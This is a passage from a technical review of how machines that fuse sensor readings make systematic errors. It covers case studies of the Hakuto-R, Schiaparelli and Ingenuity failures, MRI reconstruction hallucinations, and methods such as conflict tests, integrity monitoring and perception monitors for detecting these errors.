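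In *Perceived Pitch Versus Actual Pitch*, Veronneau, Ercoline and Yauch used flight-recorder data from a fatal airline crash to calculate the direction of the total force on the pilots during an aborted landing in heavy rain. The pitch implied by that force matched the real pitch during the first 150 feet of climb, but seconds before impact the two differed by as much as 19°. The captain, who was not flying, had ordered the other pilot to lower the nose. The perceived angles are calculations, since nobody can know what the pilots felt. Severe windshear also contributed to the danger.

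According to the aviation magazine Flying, acceleration also makes the cockpit's attitude indicator, which displays pitch and roll, show the nose too high. Because the instrument makes the same error as the pilot, checking it may seem to confirm the illusion.

A filter that models acceleration can still mistake it for tilt. Laurens and Angelaki built a Kalman filter to explain how the brain estimates head movement, in which the otolith signal is the sum of tilt and acceleration. When an unexpected acceleration begins, the filter at first attributes nearly all of the innovation to acceleration. But it carries its tilt estimate forward, while it predicts zero acceleration at every step, so the small part of each innovation attributed to tilt accumulates. Eventually the estimated tilt accounts for the whole otolith signal, and the innovation disappears even though the estimate is wrong.

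Whether this error is inherent or a mismatch depends on the filter's assumptions. A filter that treats the accelerometer as a pure gravity sensor is mismatched whenever the vehicle accelerates. Laurens and Angelaki's filter has the right physics but assumes that unexpected accelerations are brief. This is mostly true for someone on foot, and when it is true the error is inherent. On a runway, where acceleration can last half a minute, the assumption is wrong and the same error is a mismatch.

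### The altitude reading that Hakuto-R rejected

Discarding a surprising reading would have helped the tilt estimator, but it caused the loss of a Moon lander. The Japanese company ispace's Hakuto-R lander failed to land on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to the company's analysis (ispace, 2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 km and slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but its software estimated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes that it then fell freely.

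The lander's height above the ground suddenly increased when it crossed a cliff about 3 km high on the rim of a crater. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* identifies the crater as Atlas, which contained the landing site. The laser rangefinder correctly measured the increase in height, but its reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for. The software therefore classified the rangefinder as faulty and stopped using it.

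Before then, SpaceNews reports, the altitude calculated from the inertial sensors had converged with the rangefinder's measurements. But inertial sensors detect the craft's motion, which did not change when the ground dropped away beneath it. The software's prediction was reasonable over level ground but wrong by about 3 km at the cliff. ispace does not explain the other 2 km of the final error. Inertial errors accumulate without an altimeter to correct them, so they may account for the rest.

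The simple filter with a gain of 0.25 shows how much depended on the rejection rule. With a predicted variance of 16 and an altimeter variance of 48, innovations have an SD of 8 m, and a jump of 3,000 m is 375 times that. If the filter used the reading, its first estimate would be 2,250 m too low, but it would remove a quarter of the remaining error with each further reading and be within 10 m after 20 readings in total. If it rejected every reading that far from its estimate, the gap would never close, because each rejection would leave the estimate uncorrected and the next reading would be rejected too.

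ispace says the designers included the rule to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. Without any such protection, a filter would have relied on a broken altimeter as much as on a working one. The gap could mean that the altimeter had failed or that the ground had dropped, and the flaw was in how the software decided between these explanations, which is the problem that causal inference addresses.

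Suppose an altimeter fails in one descent in a thousand. Over ground known to be level, a sudden 3 km increase in its reading almost certainly means a failure. On a route that crosses a 3 km cliff, a working altimeter will certainly report the same increase, so the reading is hardly any evidence of failure. The correct interpretation therefore depended on the route. ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and it found that the pre-flight simulations had not adequately included the terrain on the way to the new site.

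ispace describes the most likely cause as software that did not perform as expected. But the rejection rule did what its designers had intended, which was to remove a reading far from the estimate. The failed assumption was that a large, sudden disagreement could only come from the sensor. This is a model mismatch rather than a coding bug, and the error would probably recur on any flight over the same rim with the same software.

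### The negative altitude of Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software combined a correct radar reading with a wrong estimate of which way was down. The most detailed public account is the report by ESA's inspector general, who chaired the inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017, in *EXOMARS 2016*).

The lander opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound and began to swing about 2.5 times a second. A fifth of a second after the peak load, it rotated faster than its inertial unit could measure, and the unit raised a flag to signal saturation. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. Adding up the assumed rotation produced an error of about 165° in the estimated orientation,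 so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

The outcome depended on how long the flag lasted. The project team believed it lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the unit, and nobody tested saturation afterwards. At an illustrative rate of 150° per second, 15 milliseconds of false rotation would add about 2°, while an error of 165° would take more than a second to build up. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

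The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute with the wrong orientation still in its computer. About a minute after the parachute opened, the radar switched on and gave consistent distances to the ground. To turn such a distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated angle between the radar beam and the vertical:

height = distance × cos(angle)

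The cosine is 1 for a beam that points straight down (0°) and −0.97 for one at 165°, so a lander 3.7 km above the ground would calculate its height as about −3.6 km. The software did not check whether the height was plausible.

The lander's software did check the radar against the inertial sensors, and this check failed for more than 5 seconds. Because the lander could not land without radar, the designers had programmed the software to use the radar anyway after a time limit. It therefore combined the radar distance with the wrong orientation. This was worse than ordinary forced fusion, because the software had correctly detected the inconsistency but was programmed to ignore it.

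The negative height estimate caused the lander to release its parachute and rear shell, then start its thrusters. The thrusters were set to turn off when the lander's estimated total energy, which combines speed and height, fell below a threshold. The large negative height put the energy estimate below that threshold at once, so the thrusters stopped as soon as the control logic permitted. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), they fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h.

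Several assumptions failed in succession. The parachute simulations left out changes in the parachute's open area, and the inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the fast rotation. NASA's simulations, which used a more detailed parachute model, produced many cases in which the rotation exceeded the inertial unit's limit. The navigation software treated a saturated reading as a measurement of a steady rate. The designers considered only radar faults when they planned for a disagreement with the radar, so the software never tested whether its orientation estimate was wrong.

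All of these are model mismatches. The inquiry found no evidence that the inertial unit had malfunctioned. It did find a sign error in how the software handled a saturated rotation rate, but tests after the flight showed that this made no difference, because the lander would have built up a large error in either direction.

Hakuto-R's software ignored its altimeter after the readings conflicted with the software's estimate, while Schiaparelli's software used its radar after a similar conflict. Both systems were designed on the assumption that such a disagreement indicated a problem with the instrument measuring distance to the ground. In both cases the instrument was right and the estimate was wrong.

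Schiaparelli is also relevant to Boyce and colleagues' 2020 claim about purpose-built machines. Tolker-Nielsen's report, published three years earlier, describes a systematic error in a machine built to land rather than to imitate people. The error arose from combining sensor readings with a false expectation. The report uses the term "bias error", not "illusion", but the error is a counterexample to the claim if errors from model mismatch count as illusions. It does not support the further idea that optimal fusion causes such errors, because an optimal estimator with a correct model of the gyroscope would not have treated the saturated reading as exact.

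### Ingenuity's wrongly timed pictures

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a similar problem on its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, but survived it. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, describes the flight in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity estimated its motion from inertial sensors and corrected the estimate with a camera that took 30 pictures of the ground each second. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where familiar rocks and ripples should appear at that time, and compared the prediction with their actual positions. It used the differences, called innovations, to correct its estimates of position, velocity and orientation.

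About 54 seconds into the flight, the image delivery system lost a picture. Every later picture then arrived with an inaccurate timestamp, which mattered more than the missing picture itself. The software therefore compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to swing back and forth, with tilts of more than 20° and spikes in power consumption.

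NASA does not state the size of the timing error. If it was one picture, or a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved about 13 cm in that time at its planned speed of 4 m/s. Rotation would have added to the discrepancy. At a height of 10 m, a 1° turn moves the point on the ground where the camera is aimed by about 17 cm. The timing error therefore produces larger false innovations when the helicopter is turning faster, and the control system responds to them by making it turn more. This probably explains why one lost picture led to continuing oscillations instead of a fixed offset.

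Ingenuity landed within about 5 m of its target. Its designers had given the control system a wide margin for errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed it to stop using camera pictures during the final descent, so that its motion estimates would stay smooth near the ground. Once it ignored the pictures, it stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at the intended speed. Ignoring a sensor helped Ingenuity land safely but led Hakuto-R to crash, so a general rule to trust or distrust readings would not have protected both.

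Ingenuity's estimator wrongly assumed that each picture's recorded time was correct. Unlike the other two cases, this one began with a bug in the system that delivered the pictures. The estimator then had a wrong model of what the camera should see, so one fault led to a long series of false corrections. Repairing the delivery system would remove the whole problem without changing how the estimator combines its cues, so the error is best classed as a fault that looked like an illusion.

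### False structure in medical images

Each spacecraft had a sensor or a record that could have exposed its false assumption. Medical scanners, by contrast, sometimes leave out information on purpose. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner builds a picture from measurements of the picture's spatial frequencies, which describe its coarse and fine patterns. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, and at an acceleration factor of 8 the scanner takes about an eighth of the full set. Many different pictures then fit the data, and a reconstruction program has to select one. If the program is a trained network, the picture it produces depends on what was common in the training scans.

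A simplified example shows how this can both remove and add structure. Suppose a small lesion appears in 2% of scans, and a full scan gives a reading of 1 if the lesion is there and 0 if it isn't, with a noise variance of 0.04. Suppose also that an acceleration factor of 8 multiplies that variance by 8. For a patient with the lesion and a reading of exactly 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lesion is e^(1/(2 × variance)), which is about 268,000 for the full scan but only 4.8 at a factor of 8. With the 2% prior, the posterior probability of the lesion falls from almost 1 to 0.09. A network that minimises squared error outputs the posterior mean, so it would show the lesion at 9% of its true strength.

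The same calculation works in reverse for a fold that 98% of brains have. If a patient lacks the fold and the reading is exactly 0, the network will still show the fold at 91% strength.

| Acceleration factor | Strength of a rare lesion that is present | Strength of a common fold that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full scan) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

These errors are inherent, because the calculation uses the right prior and the right noise. The network would have the lowest average error, but the errors would fall mainly on patients with unusual anatomy, much like the person in seat B of the conference room. Some generative models draw one plausible picture instead of averaging over all of them. At a factor of 8, such a model would show the missing fold at full strength in 91% of reconstructions, with no faintness or blur to indicate doubt. A network trained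 on one group of patients and used on another would also have a wrong prior, which would add a mismatch error to the inherent one.

Real scans show both kinds of change. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) took complete brain scans, kept a third of the measurements and reconstructed the pictures with a U-Net, a common type of image network. In one region the network removed a sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface, and distorted the folds around it. Researchers and a medical officer reviewed the regions that the study's method had marked as false in four test images. Hand-written priors can distort pictures too. False structure also appeared in pictures from PLS-TV, an older technique that uses a hand-written preference for smooth areas with sharp edges instead of a trained network.

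*Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) evaluated a diffusion model that reconstructs newborns' MRI scans from incomplete measurements. The researchers simulated faster scanning by discarding measurements from complete scans, and readers compared the model's reconstructions with images from the complete scans. The model added slight structure in a small percentage of cases and removed structure even more rarely. The researchers did not test whether the additions would change a diagnosis.

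*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) confirms the general trend in the table, reporting that lost or false tissue features become more likely as scanners collect less data. It says hallucinations may not be entirely avoidable, because a reconstruction network normally returns one picture for each set of measurements. If two patients' brains differ but would produce the same measurements, the network must be wrong about at least one of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) examines this limit mathematically and tests a U-Net on brain scans at a factor of 8. Searching the existing scans for other pictures that fit the same measurements did not predict the network's hallucinations, so a hospital could not rely on its archive to show which patients were at risk.

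How often this happens in practice is uncertain, partly because many studies do not look for it. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviews 263 studies, only 63 of which state an acceleration factor.

| Highest acceleration factor in the study | Studies | Studies in which people assessed the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to under 4 | 32 | 22% |
| 4 to under 8 | 17 | 29% |
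| 8 or more | 14 | 36% |

Eleven of the 63 studies (17%) recorded hallucination or unstable reconstruction. The review treats its counts as lower bounds, and the percentage does not measure the share of patients or images affected. Even at factors of 8 or more, where the prior has the most influence, 9 of the 14 studies reported no assessment by a human reader.

Most studies instead rely on scores that compare a reconstruction with the full scan, and these scores can miss small false structures. A 25-pixel lesion covers about 0.02% of a 320 by 320 image, so erasing it barely changes the average error. None of the 63 studies reported a rank correlation between such a score and readers' judgements, which would have shown whether readers preferred the images that scored best.

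## Detecting an illusion from inside the system

A machine in service rarely has access to the true state of the world, so it has to detect an illusion from its own readings, predictions and outputs. Low confidence is an unreliable sign. Forced fusion gives the same small SD whether its cues agree or conflict, and the speech recogniser AV-HuBERT assigned high confidence to syllables that nobody had said.

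A network's confidence can even be higher when it misses something. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied CenterPoint, a network that finds vehicles and people in laser scans of a street. They compared scans in which it missed something on the road ahead with scans in which it missed nothing. If low confidence were a useful warning, confidence would usually be lower in the scan with a miss. It was lower in only 43.6% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. They think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and also more chances of a high confidence score.

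### Testing whether two cues conflict

A system can instead compare its cues directly. If a light and a sound share a source, the difference between the camera reading v and the microphone reading a averages zero and has variance σv² + σa². The test divides the squared difference by this expected variance:

conflict = (v − a)² / (σv² + σa²)

With Gaussian noise and a single source, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For the earlier camera and microphones, with SDs of 1 and 5 degrees, the alarm therefore sounds when the readings differ by more than √(3.84 × (1² + 5²)), or about 10 degrees.

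| Distance between light and sound | Error in the sound's position under forced fusion | Chance of an alarm from one pair of readings | Chance of an alarm from the average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 5% | 5% |
| 2° | 1.9° | 7% | 24% |
| 5° | 4.8° | 17% | 87% |
| 10° | 9.6° | 50% | over 99% |
| 15° | 14.4° | 84% | over 99% |

At a separation of 5 degrees, the system misplaces the sound by nearly five times the SD it reports, yet a single pair of readings triggers the alarm only one time in six. A looser threshold would catch more of these errors but raise more false alarms, and at ten readings a second the 5% threshold already produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 readings would require a threshold of almost 20 degrees, which would miss even more of the errors.

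Averaging ten independent pairs of readings lowers the 5% threshold to about 3.2 degrees. The system has to average the differences before squaring them. If it squares each difference first and adds up the results, the chance of detecting a 5-degree separation is only about 52%. Squaring discards the direction of each difference, and a constant direction distinguishes a real conflict from noise. Averaging also works only if the sources stay still and the noise changes from one reading to the next, so ten readings distorted by the same echo are little better than one.

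The test depends on the stated noise figures too. If the system uses an SD of 10 degrees for its microphones instead of 5, it will not raise an alarm until the readings differ by almost 20 degrees. If fog raises the camera's SD to 10 degrees and the system still uses 1, it will raise an alarm about 37% of the time when both readings come from the same source.

### Testing a filter's innovations

A Kalman filter can run the same test on a single sensor by comparing each reading with the filter's prediction. The difference is called the innovation, and the normalised innovation squared is its square divided by its predicted variance. If the lander's prediction has a variance of 16 and its altimeter a variance of 48, the innovation has a variance of 16 + 48 = 64. An innovation of 10 m then gives 100/64, or about 1.6, well within the normal range. With several sensors the statistic becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν,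 where ν is the list of innovations and S is their covariance, and the chi-squared distribution has one degree of freedom for each reading.

Engineers also average this statistic over many readings. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), the average divided by the number of degrees of freedom should be close to one. A higher value means the filter underestimates its uncertainty or is biased, and a lower value means it overestimates its uncertainty.

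The innovation test works best at the start of an error. For the level vehicle that accelerates, the first innovation of 11.5 degrees gives a normalised innovation squared of about 132, far above the 5% limit of 3.84. But the filter then moves its estimate towards the false reading, so the innovations shrink. With a blending constant of 10 seconds, the test stops detecting the error after about 18 seconds, when the estimated pitch is wrong by 9.5 degrees.

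Rejecting surprising readings can also spoil the test. Many filters use a gate, a rule that discards any reading whose innovation is too large. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) points out that the surviving innovations no longer follow the chi-squared distribution. With one sensor and a gate that keeps 95% of good readings, a perfectly tuned filter will have an average normalized squared innovation of 0.76 instead of 1. If the real innovations are 30% larger than the filter assumes, the average would be about 0.94, so the filter would look almost perfectly tuned. Without the gate, the average would be 1.69.

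A program that adjusts the noise figure until the average reaches 1 will therefore make the figure too small, which tightens the gate, rejects more good readings and can start the cycle again. Or's remedy is to divide the average by the value expected after gating. In a simulated tracking problem, ordinary tuning produced a biased noise figure, while the corrected version's figure stayed close to the true one.

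### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has the most developed form of conflict testing. A satellite receiver usually has more measurements than it needs to calculate its position and clock error. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) finds the position that best fits all the measurements, sums the squared residuals and compares the total with a chi-squared threshold.

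Since some faults will pass this test, the receiver also calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that should hold even if a fault has escaped detection. If the protection level exceeds the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the receiver declares itself unavailable. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, give a version of the formula:

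protection level = (error per unit of conflict) × (largest conflict the test might miss) + (margin for ordinary noise)

The example of the light and the sound shows why such a bound is so much wider than the reported SD. Suppose the system wants to locate the sound, so a light from another source acts as a faulty cue. Each degree of fault in the camera moves the fused estimate by 0.96 degrees. The conflict has an SD of 5.1 degrees, so a camera fault of one conflict SD moves the estimate by 4.9 degrees. A test with a 5% threshold will miss a fault of 5.05 SDs about once in a thousand times, and a fault that large moves the estimate by about 25 degrees. Adding a margin of 3.3 reported SDs for ordinary noise brings the protection level to about 28 degrees. For a fault in the microphones, the protection level is only about 4 degrees, because the fused estimate hardly depends on them.

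The conflict test reacts identically to a 10-degree fault in either sensor, although a fault in one does 25 times as much harm as a fault in the other. The test also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The Hakuto-R lander, for example, detected a conflict and rejected the correct reading. Adding sensors helps with both problems, because with three sensors, the two that agree can outvote a faulty one.

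Beyer Bruvik and colleagues adapted the method to an aircraft that works out its position from a camera image of a runway. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway, which gives eight pixel coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements remain for checking. That is enough to cover one badly placed corner, but covering more would require extra features such as painted markings. The formula also requires the rate at which each kind of fault occurs. Satellite operators have historical records of this, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a figure for the neural network.

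The tightness of the bound also depends on the assumed error distribution. Yan (2025), in *Jackknife ARAIM*, reports that the usual Gaussian models can make the bound looser than necessary. In a test with GPS alone, a method for non-Gaussian errors reduced the vertical protection level from 50 m to below 45 m.

On the ground, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, tested such monitoring on a car that combined satellite and inertial measurements in Hong Kong. They added false errors to the recorded satellite distances:

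| Error added | Response |
|---|---|
| Sudden 60 m error on one satellite | Screened out before it reached the main test |
| Error on one satellite growing by 2 m per second, up to 80 m | Reached 73% of the main alarm threshold; another check withdrew the protection level for one second |
| Different errors of up to 80 m on the GPS satellites | First main alarm after six seconds |
| +30 m on one satellite and −30 m on another, for one second | Reached 97% of the threshold, no alarm |

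Whenever the system issued a protection level, the actual position error stayed within it. The gradual error is the most relevant here, because illusions are also persistent and need not begin with a jump. It went almost undetected, but the resulting position error stayed within the protection level. The system's caution reduced its availability. With a horizontal limit of 15 m, it was available 88% of the time on the more open route and 21% of the time among tall buildings.

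### Comparing each sense with the fused result

*Optimality and Limitations of Audio-Visual Integration for Cognitive Systems* (Boyce et al.) suggests a related check, in which a system compares the estimate from each sense alone with the combined estimate. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way to detect illusions in a working machine.

When the fused estimate is a weighted average, comparing it with the microphone reading adds nothing to the conflict test. The two differ by w × (v − a), which is the conflict multiplied by a constant. This constant cancels when the system divides by the expected variance, so the two tests are the same.

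A neural network is less predictable, so the comparison could reveal more. The McGurk tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that the comparison would often work for clean speech, because AV-HuBERT gave fusion responses to the sound "ba" only when the video showed mismatched lips. A program that ran the network with and without the video would have detected the change.

In noise, however, a difference between the outputs with and without video usually means that the video has corrected an error. In babble as loud as the speech, adding video cut AV-HuBERT's word error rate by about ten percentage points, so the two outputs must have differed on at least about one word in ten, and most of those differences must have been corrections. An alarm that went off at every difference would therefore go off most often when the video was correcting errors. To tell corrections from illusions, it would need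 an estimate of the noise in the audio.

A finer comparison measures how much each sense contributes to an answer. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) does this for six speech recognisers using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Suppose a word's log-probability is −5 with no input, −1 with sound alone, −3 with lips alone and −0.5 with both. Adding the sound first raises it by 4, and adding it second raises it by 2.5, so the sound's contribution is the average, 3.25. The lips' contribution is the average of 2 and 0.5, or 1.25. The sound therefore accounts for 72% of the total. The actual method divides both streams into many small pieces and samples 2,000 combinations of them.

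In clean conditions, the sound's share was between 63% and 73% for most of the recognisers. With babble ten times as powerful as the speech, it fell to about 38–46%. One recogniser, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to how it merges the streams, using learned weights that don't change with the quality of the input. The same kind of fault misleads a camera in fog when it relies on one stored noise figure. In Auto-AVSR, the fault was detectable with this measure without any mismatched clips.

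Cappellazzo and colleagues regard the remaining reliance on sound in heavy noise as a bias. They may be right, but they did not calculate how much reliance on sound would be right, and even noisy sound can help distinguish words that look alike on the lips.

A more basic weakness of the measure as an alarm is that it does not indicate whether an answer is correct. At a given noise level, the shares were nearly the same for sentences that the recognisers transcribed well and those they transcribed badly. In heavy noise, for example, the sound's share in the recogniser Omni-AVSR stayed at 45–46% across the whole range of error rates. The method also needs thousands of extra calculations per answer, so it is better suited to examining a recogniser before release than to checking it in use.

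### Monitors for vehicle perception

Self-driving cars often have several sensors covering the same road, which allows more elaborate cross-checks. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tested it in a simulator that supplied the true positions of all objects. Apollo produces four lists of obstacles, one each from its camera, radar and laser scanner (LiDAR), and a fourth that combines all three. The monitor compares each of the six pairs of lists in the area that both cover. It checks whether they contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 m of each other, and whether they have the same label, which makes 18 tests in total.

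One failed test shows only that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but the pattern of failures across several tests can suggest which one. If the camera disagrees with both the radar and the LiDAR while those two agree, the simplest explanation is a camera error. Antonante and colleagues tried several ways to find the best explanation, including a probabilistic model that learns how reliable each test is.

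Most versions of the monitor detected over 80% of the cases in which something was wrong, and over 90% of their alarms were correct. Working out which part had failed was harder. The probabilistic model, which had the best overall accuracy, found 67% of the faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Based on its earlier work in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), the group had expected that checking consistency over time would help. When the monitor also compared successive moments, the best precision for faults in the obstacle lists rose from around 90% to 97%.

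One simulated drive shows how the approach can work and then fail. The camera missed a deer crossing the road, but the radar detected it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's view and came into the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR missed it too. For a few metres, the camera and LiDAR outputs agreed, both showing a clear road, and the alarm stopped.

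A monitor that reacts to every inconsistency would make a car stop far too often. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes raising an alarm only if an error makes the planned route unsafe. When another monitor finds an error, the program constructs a plausible corrected scene and compares its collision risk with that of the scene the car perceived. In 100 simulated scenarios, it caught 22 of the 24 that ended in a collision and raised false alarms in 5 of the other 76. A more cautious method that assumed the worst about other drivers caught slightly more of the collisions, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

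Those figures cover only the risk calculation, not a complete monitor. The researchers made the corrected scenes by adding a little noise to the true ones. In practice, the program would have to build the corrected scenes from whatever sensor was still accurate, and the method assumes there is one.

Yatbaz and colleagues did not need a second sensor. They trained a small network to recognise patterns of activity inside CenterPoint that tend to accompany a missed object. Their monitor uses several successive scans. It ranked a scan with a missed object above a scan without one in 70% of comparisons, which is much better than confidence but still produces many false alarms. The last column of the table is based on the share of test scans that contained a miss, which was 15%.

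| Scans with a miss that the monitor flags | Scans without a miss that it also flags | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the strictest setting, an alarm from the monitor hardly changes the odds that CenterPoint has missed an object. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a safety system on its own.

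Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so a monitor can also compare the reasoning with the plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that look for contradictions between the two. Two of the nine unsafe plans in its main test set were consistent with the reasoning, as were five of the 15 in a harder set, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed all seven. If a model wrongly infers that the road is clear, its reasoning and its plan can both follow from that error and agree with each other.

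### Probe sets with known answers

The alarms described so far run while the machine is in use. Before the machine is put into use, testers can measure its illusions directly by presenting inputs for which they know the answer. Since an illusion is a conditional bias, they hold the true state fixed, repeat the measurement and average the errors. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, estimating the bias to within half a degree takes about 400 repetitions.

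A useful probe set contains each cue alone, matching cues, and cues that conflict by different amounts. The pattern of errors helps identify how the system combines cues. If the reported position of a sound shifts towards a light by a constant fraction of the distance between them, the system always fuses the cues. If the shift grows and then shrinks as the distance increases, the system is separating distant cues, as a causal inference observer would. Repeating the set with blurred pictures or added noise shows whether the system adjusts the weight it gives each cue when the cue becomes less reliable.

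The order of the probes can matter for a system that updates its expectations. Boyce and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to experience the McGurk effect when the mismatched clips came among many matching ones. A test containing only mismatches might therefore miss an illusion that appears in ordinary use, where nearly everything matches. Boyce and colleagues also propose a catalogue of conditions known to produce such errors, which designers could consult when deciding how strongly a machine should combine its senses, and which would serve equally well as a list of probes.

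Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, ran a probe of this kind on a real car. They fixed a poster of a car to a box and put it in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The camera-based network classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR-based network detected no vehicle. As the car approached, a monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. This shows that the alarm can work outside a simulator, but the test was a single staged scene, and the study reports no detection or false-alarm rates. The box was also a real obstacle, so stopping was right whichever network the car relied on.

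In another scene, a person lay on the road, and a second monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. The retrained network is presumably safer, but the scene can no longer test how the car handles something new. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with vision-language models that give the textbook answer to famous illusions. Testers need new tests, as well as altered versions of familiar ones in which the usual answer is wrong.

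A system can fail a probe without having a defect. The conference unit would fail every probe in which the person in seat B spoke, although it uses the best rule for its room. Testers can check for a defect by calculating the bias an optimal system would show with the same sensors and prior, then looking for errors beyond that bias.

Passing a set of probes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a system makes no errors in 300 independent probes, its true error rate on such inputs could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The probes cover only the conditions someone thought to include. Testing before the Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R missions missed the conditions that led to both crashes.

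### Errors that leave no conflict

Every alarm that compares parts of a system depends on at least one part being right, or wrong in a different way from the others. If two sensors are both off by 10 degrees in the same direction, their difference is zero and the fused estimate is off by 10 degrees. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues show that RAIM has the same limit. A set of faults that exactly imitates a change in position shifts the estimate by the full amount of that change and leaves the conflict statistic unchanged, so the protection level is infinite unless the designers restrict which faults can occur together.

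A shared prior routinely produces such errors. If two speed sensors each have a noise SD of 5 and apply the same prior, with mean 0 and SD 10, both report 16 on average for an object moving at 20. Comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error because they agree, and averaging them doesn't reduce the bias. Two networks trained on the same photographs could make the same errors for a similar reason, even if their designs differ.

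With a single sensor, the system can only compare the reading with the prior. Readings should have an SD of √(100 + 25), or 11.2, so the 5% alarm sounds when a reading exceeds 21.9 in either direction. An object moving at 20 will not set it off about two times in three. When the alarm does sound, the system cannot tell a fast object from an unusually noisy reading.

Detecting these errors requires a reference that does not share the system's sensor or prior. Engineers can then divide the squared error, rather than the squared innovation, by the variance the system reports. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that this test needs the true state, so engineers can run it only in simulation or with an external measuring system.

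On the more open of the Hong Kong routes, the car's estimated position averaged 7.2 m too far north. A position calculated from the satellites alone averaged 7.0 m too far north, so comparing the two would have revealed almost none of the offset. Hu and colleagues found it because the car also carried a much better navigation unit, whose data they refined after the drive and used as a reference. Against this reference, 79% of the horizontal errors were more than three times the SD that the system reported, when fewer than 0.3% should have been. They suspect that slowly changing errors in the measured distances to the satellites, such as those caused by delays in the upper atmosphere, affected both estimates.

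The protection levels held on this drive because they included an allowance for such biases, but the smallest margin was 0.44 m, only slightly more than the reference's possible error of up to 0.40 m. The errors also changed so slowly that the 1,310 horizontal comparisons were equivalent to only about 24 independent ones. With no failures in 24 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 12%, whereas the system's target is one in ten million.

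## Preventing or reducing the errors

Detecting an error helps only if the machine can then produce a better answer. Designers can change the estimator's priors, noise model, assumptions about how the cues are related, or loss function, or they can supply better readings. Each change usually makes the estimator somewhat less accurate in situations where the original design worked well.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far | Main cost |
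|---|---|---|---|
| Infer whether cues share a source | Assumption of one source | Simulations, recordings, laboratory robots | Less benefit from fusion |
| Robust estimation | Noise model | Field use in robot mapping | May discard true but surprising readings |
| Covariance intersection | Assumption of independent errors | Mathematical proof | Overstates uncertainty when errors are independent |
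| Changed loss function | Penalty for each error | Proposed | Higher average error |
| Better evidence | Readings | Simulations, recordings, hardware demonstrations | Time and equipment |
| Training on conflicts | Learned expectations | Simulations | Too little fusion if conflicts are overrepresented |
| Catalogue of risky conditions | Weights in listed conditions | Proposed | Misses unlisted conditions |

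### Inferring the source before fusing

Lee and colleagues' causal inference layer works with existing audio and video networks and estimates the probability that a sound's source is visible. In tests with one sound from inside the camera's view and one from outside it, the layer gave the sound from inside the higher probability 92% of the time. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average.

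They also compared it with a network trained on sound and video together, this time using stereo recordings:

| Method | Average direction error, all sounds | Source on screen | Source off screen |
|---|---|---|---|
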